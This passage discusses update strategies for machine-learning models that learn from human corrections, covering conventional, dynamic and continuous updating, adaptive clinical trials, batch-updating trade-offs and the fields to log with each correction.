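Hatherley distinguishes three approaches. In conventional updating, developers retrain occasionally, often after someone reports a problem. In dynamic updating, they monitor the model constantly but still release separate versions. In continuous updating, the model routinely takes in new data.

*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) argues for continuous learning in medicine. It points out that language models can learn from users' feedback, and that the people and routines around a model keep changing even when the model is frozen. Doctors already have experience with trials that change as results arrive, such as those that adjust which treatment new patients receive. A hospital could test a learning system in the same way, with a control group that doesn't use it.

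The control group is important because Rosenthal and colleagues want the system to respond to falling performance whatever the cause, and with correction labels the cause matters. If an alert model appears to get worse because doctors are preventing the deaths it predicts, automatic retraining would weaken a model that works.

Batch updating gives developers time to test each version and collect labels that arrive late. At Ant International, about a third of the fraud labels took more than a month to arrive. Batch updating also limits the differences that Hatherley expects when hospitals update their copies of a model separately, which could lead to the same patient receiving different diagnoses at different hospitals. However, it delays corrections, so a fraud model that changes once a quarter will miss new schemes for weeks, and a moderation model may keep removing posts that contain a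 newly popular phrase.

For models that learn from corrections, dynamic updating is usually the safer choice. The audit in the running example takes a month to estimate each group's error rate to within four or five percentage points, so staff can't use it to approve a new version every day. They can still fix urgent mistakes between updates by changing a threshold or deleting a wrong entry from a matching list. Continuous learning is easier to justify where true labels arrive quickly and mistakes are easy to reverse. Rosenthal and colleagues themselves expect it to help more with writing clinical notes than with reading images, and think the risks may outweigh the benefits in surgical robots.

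### What to record with each correction

Most of these tests need information that an appeals or override log may not contain. The table lists five fields to store in addition to the original decision, the review result and the date.

| Field | Example | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| **Reason** | Exception applies: medical image | Decide whether to change the label, the inputs or a rule; exclude default decisions |
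| **Reviewer** | Staff code, role, languages | Estimate error rates for different kinds of reviewer |
| **Model's answer visible?** | Hidden until the first answer | Separate blind labels from those that anchoring may have affected |
| **How the case was selected** | Random audit, 10% probability | Calculate the weight, here 10; keep audits apart from appeals |
| **Model version** | Version 14, threshold 80% | Find the labels that a withdrawn version influenced |

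The reviewer's code can be a pseudonym, as long as it stays the same from case to case.

Hospitals also need a record when nobody corrects a prediction. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, an article about the simulations by Vaid and colleagues, stresses the need to track which people a model's predictions have affected.

Staff can sometimes add a missing reason later by rereading the case, but they usually can't reconstruct what was on the reviewer's screen or the probability that an audit would select the case. The software has to save both at the time of the review.
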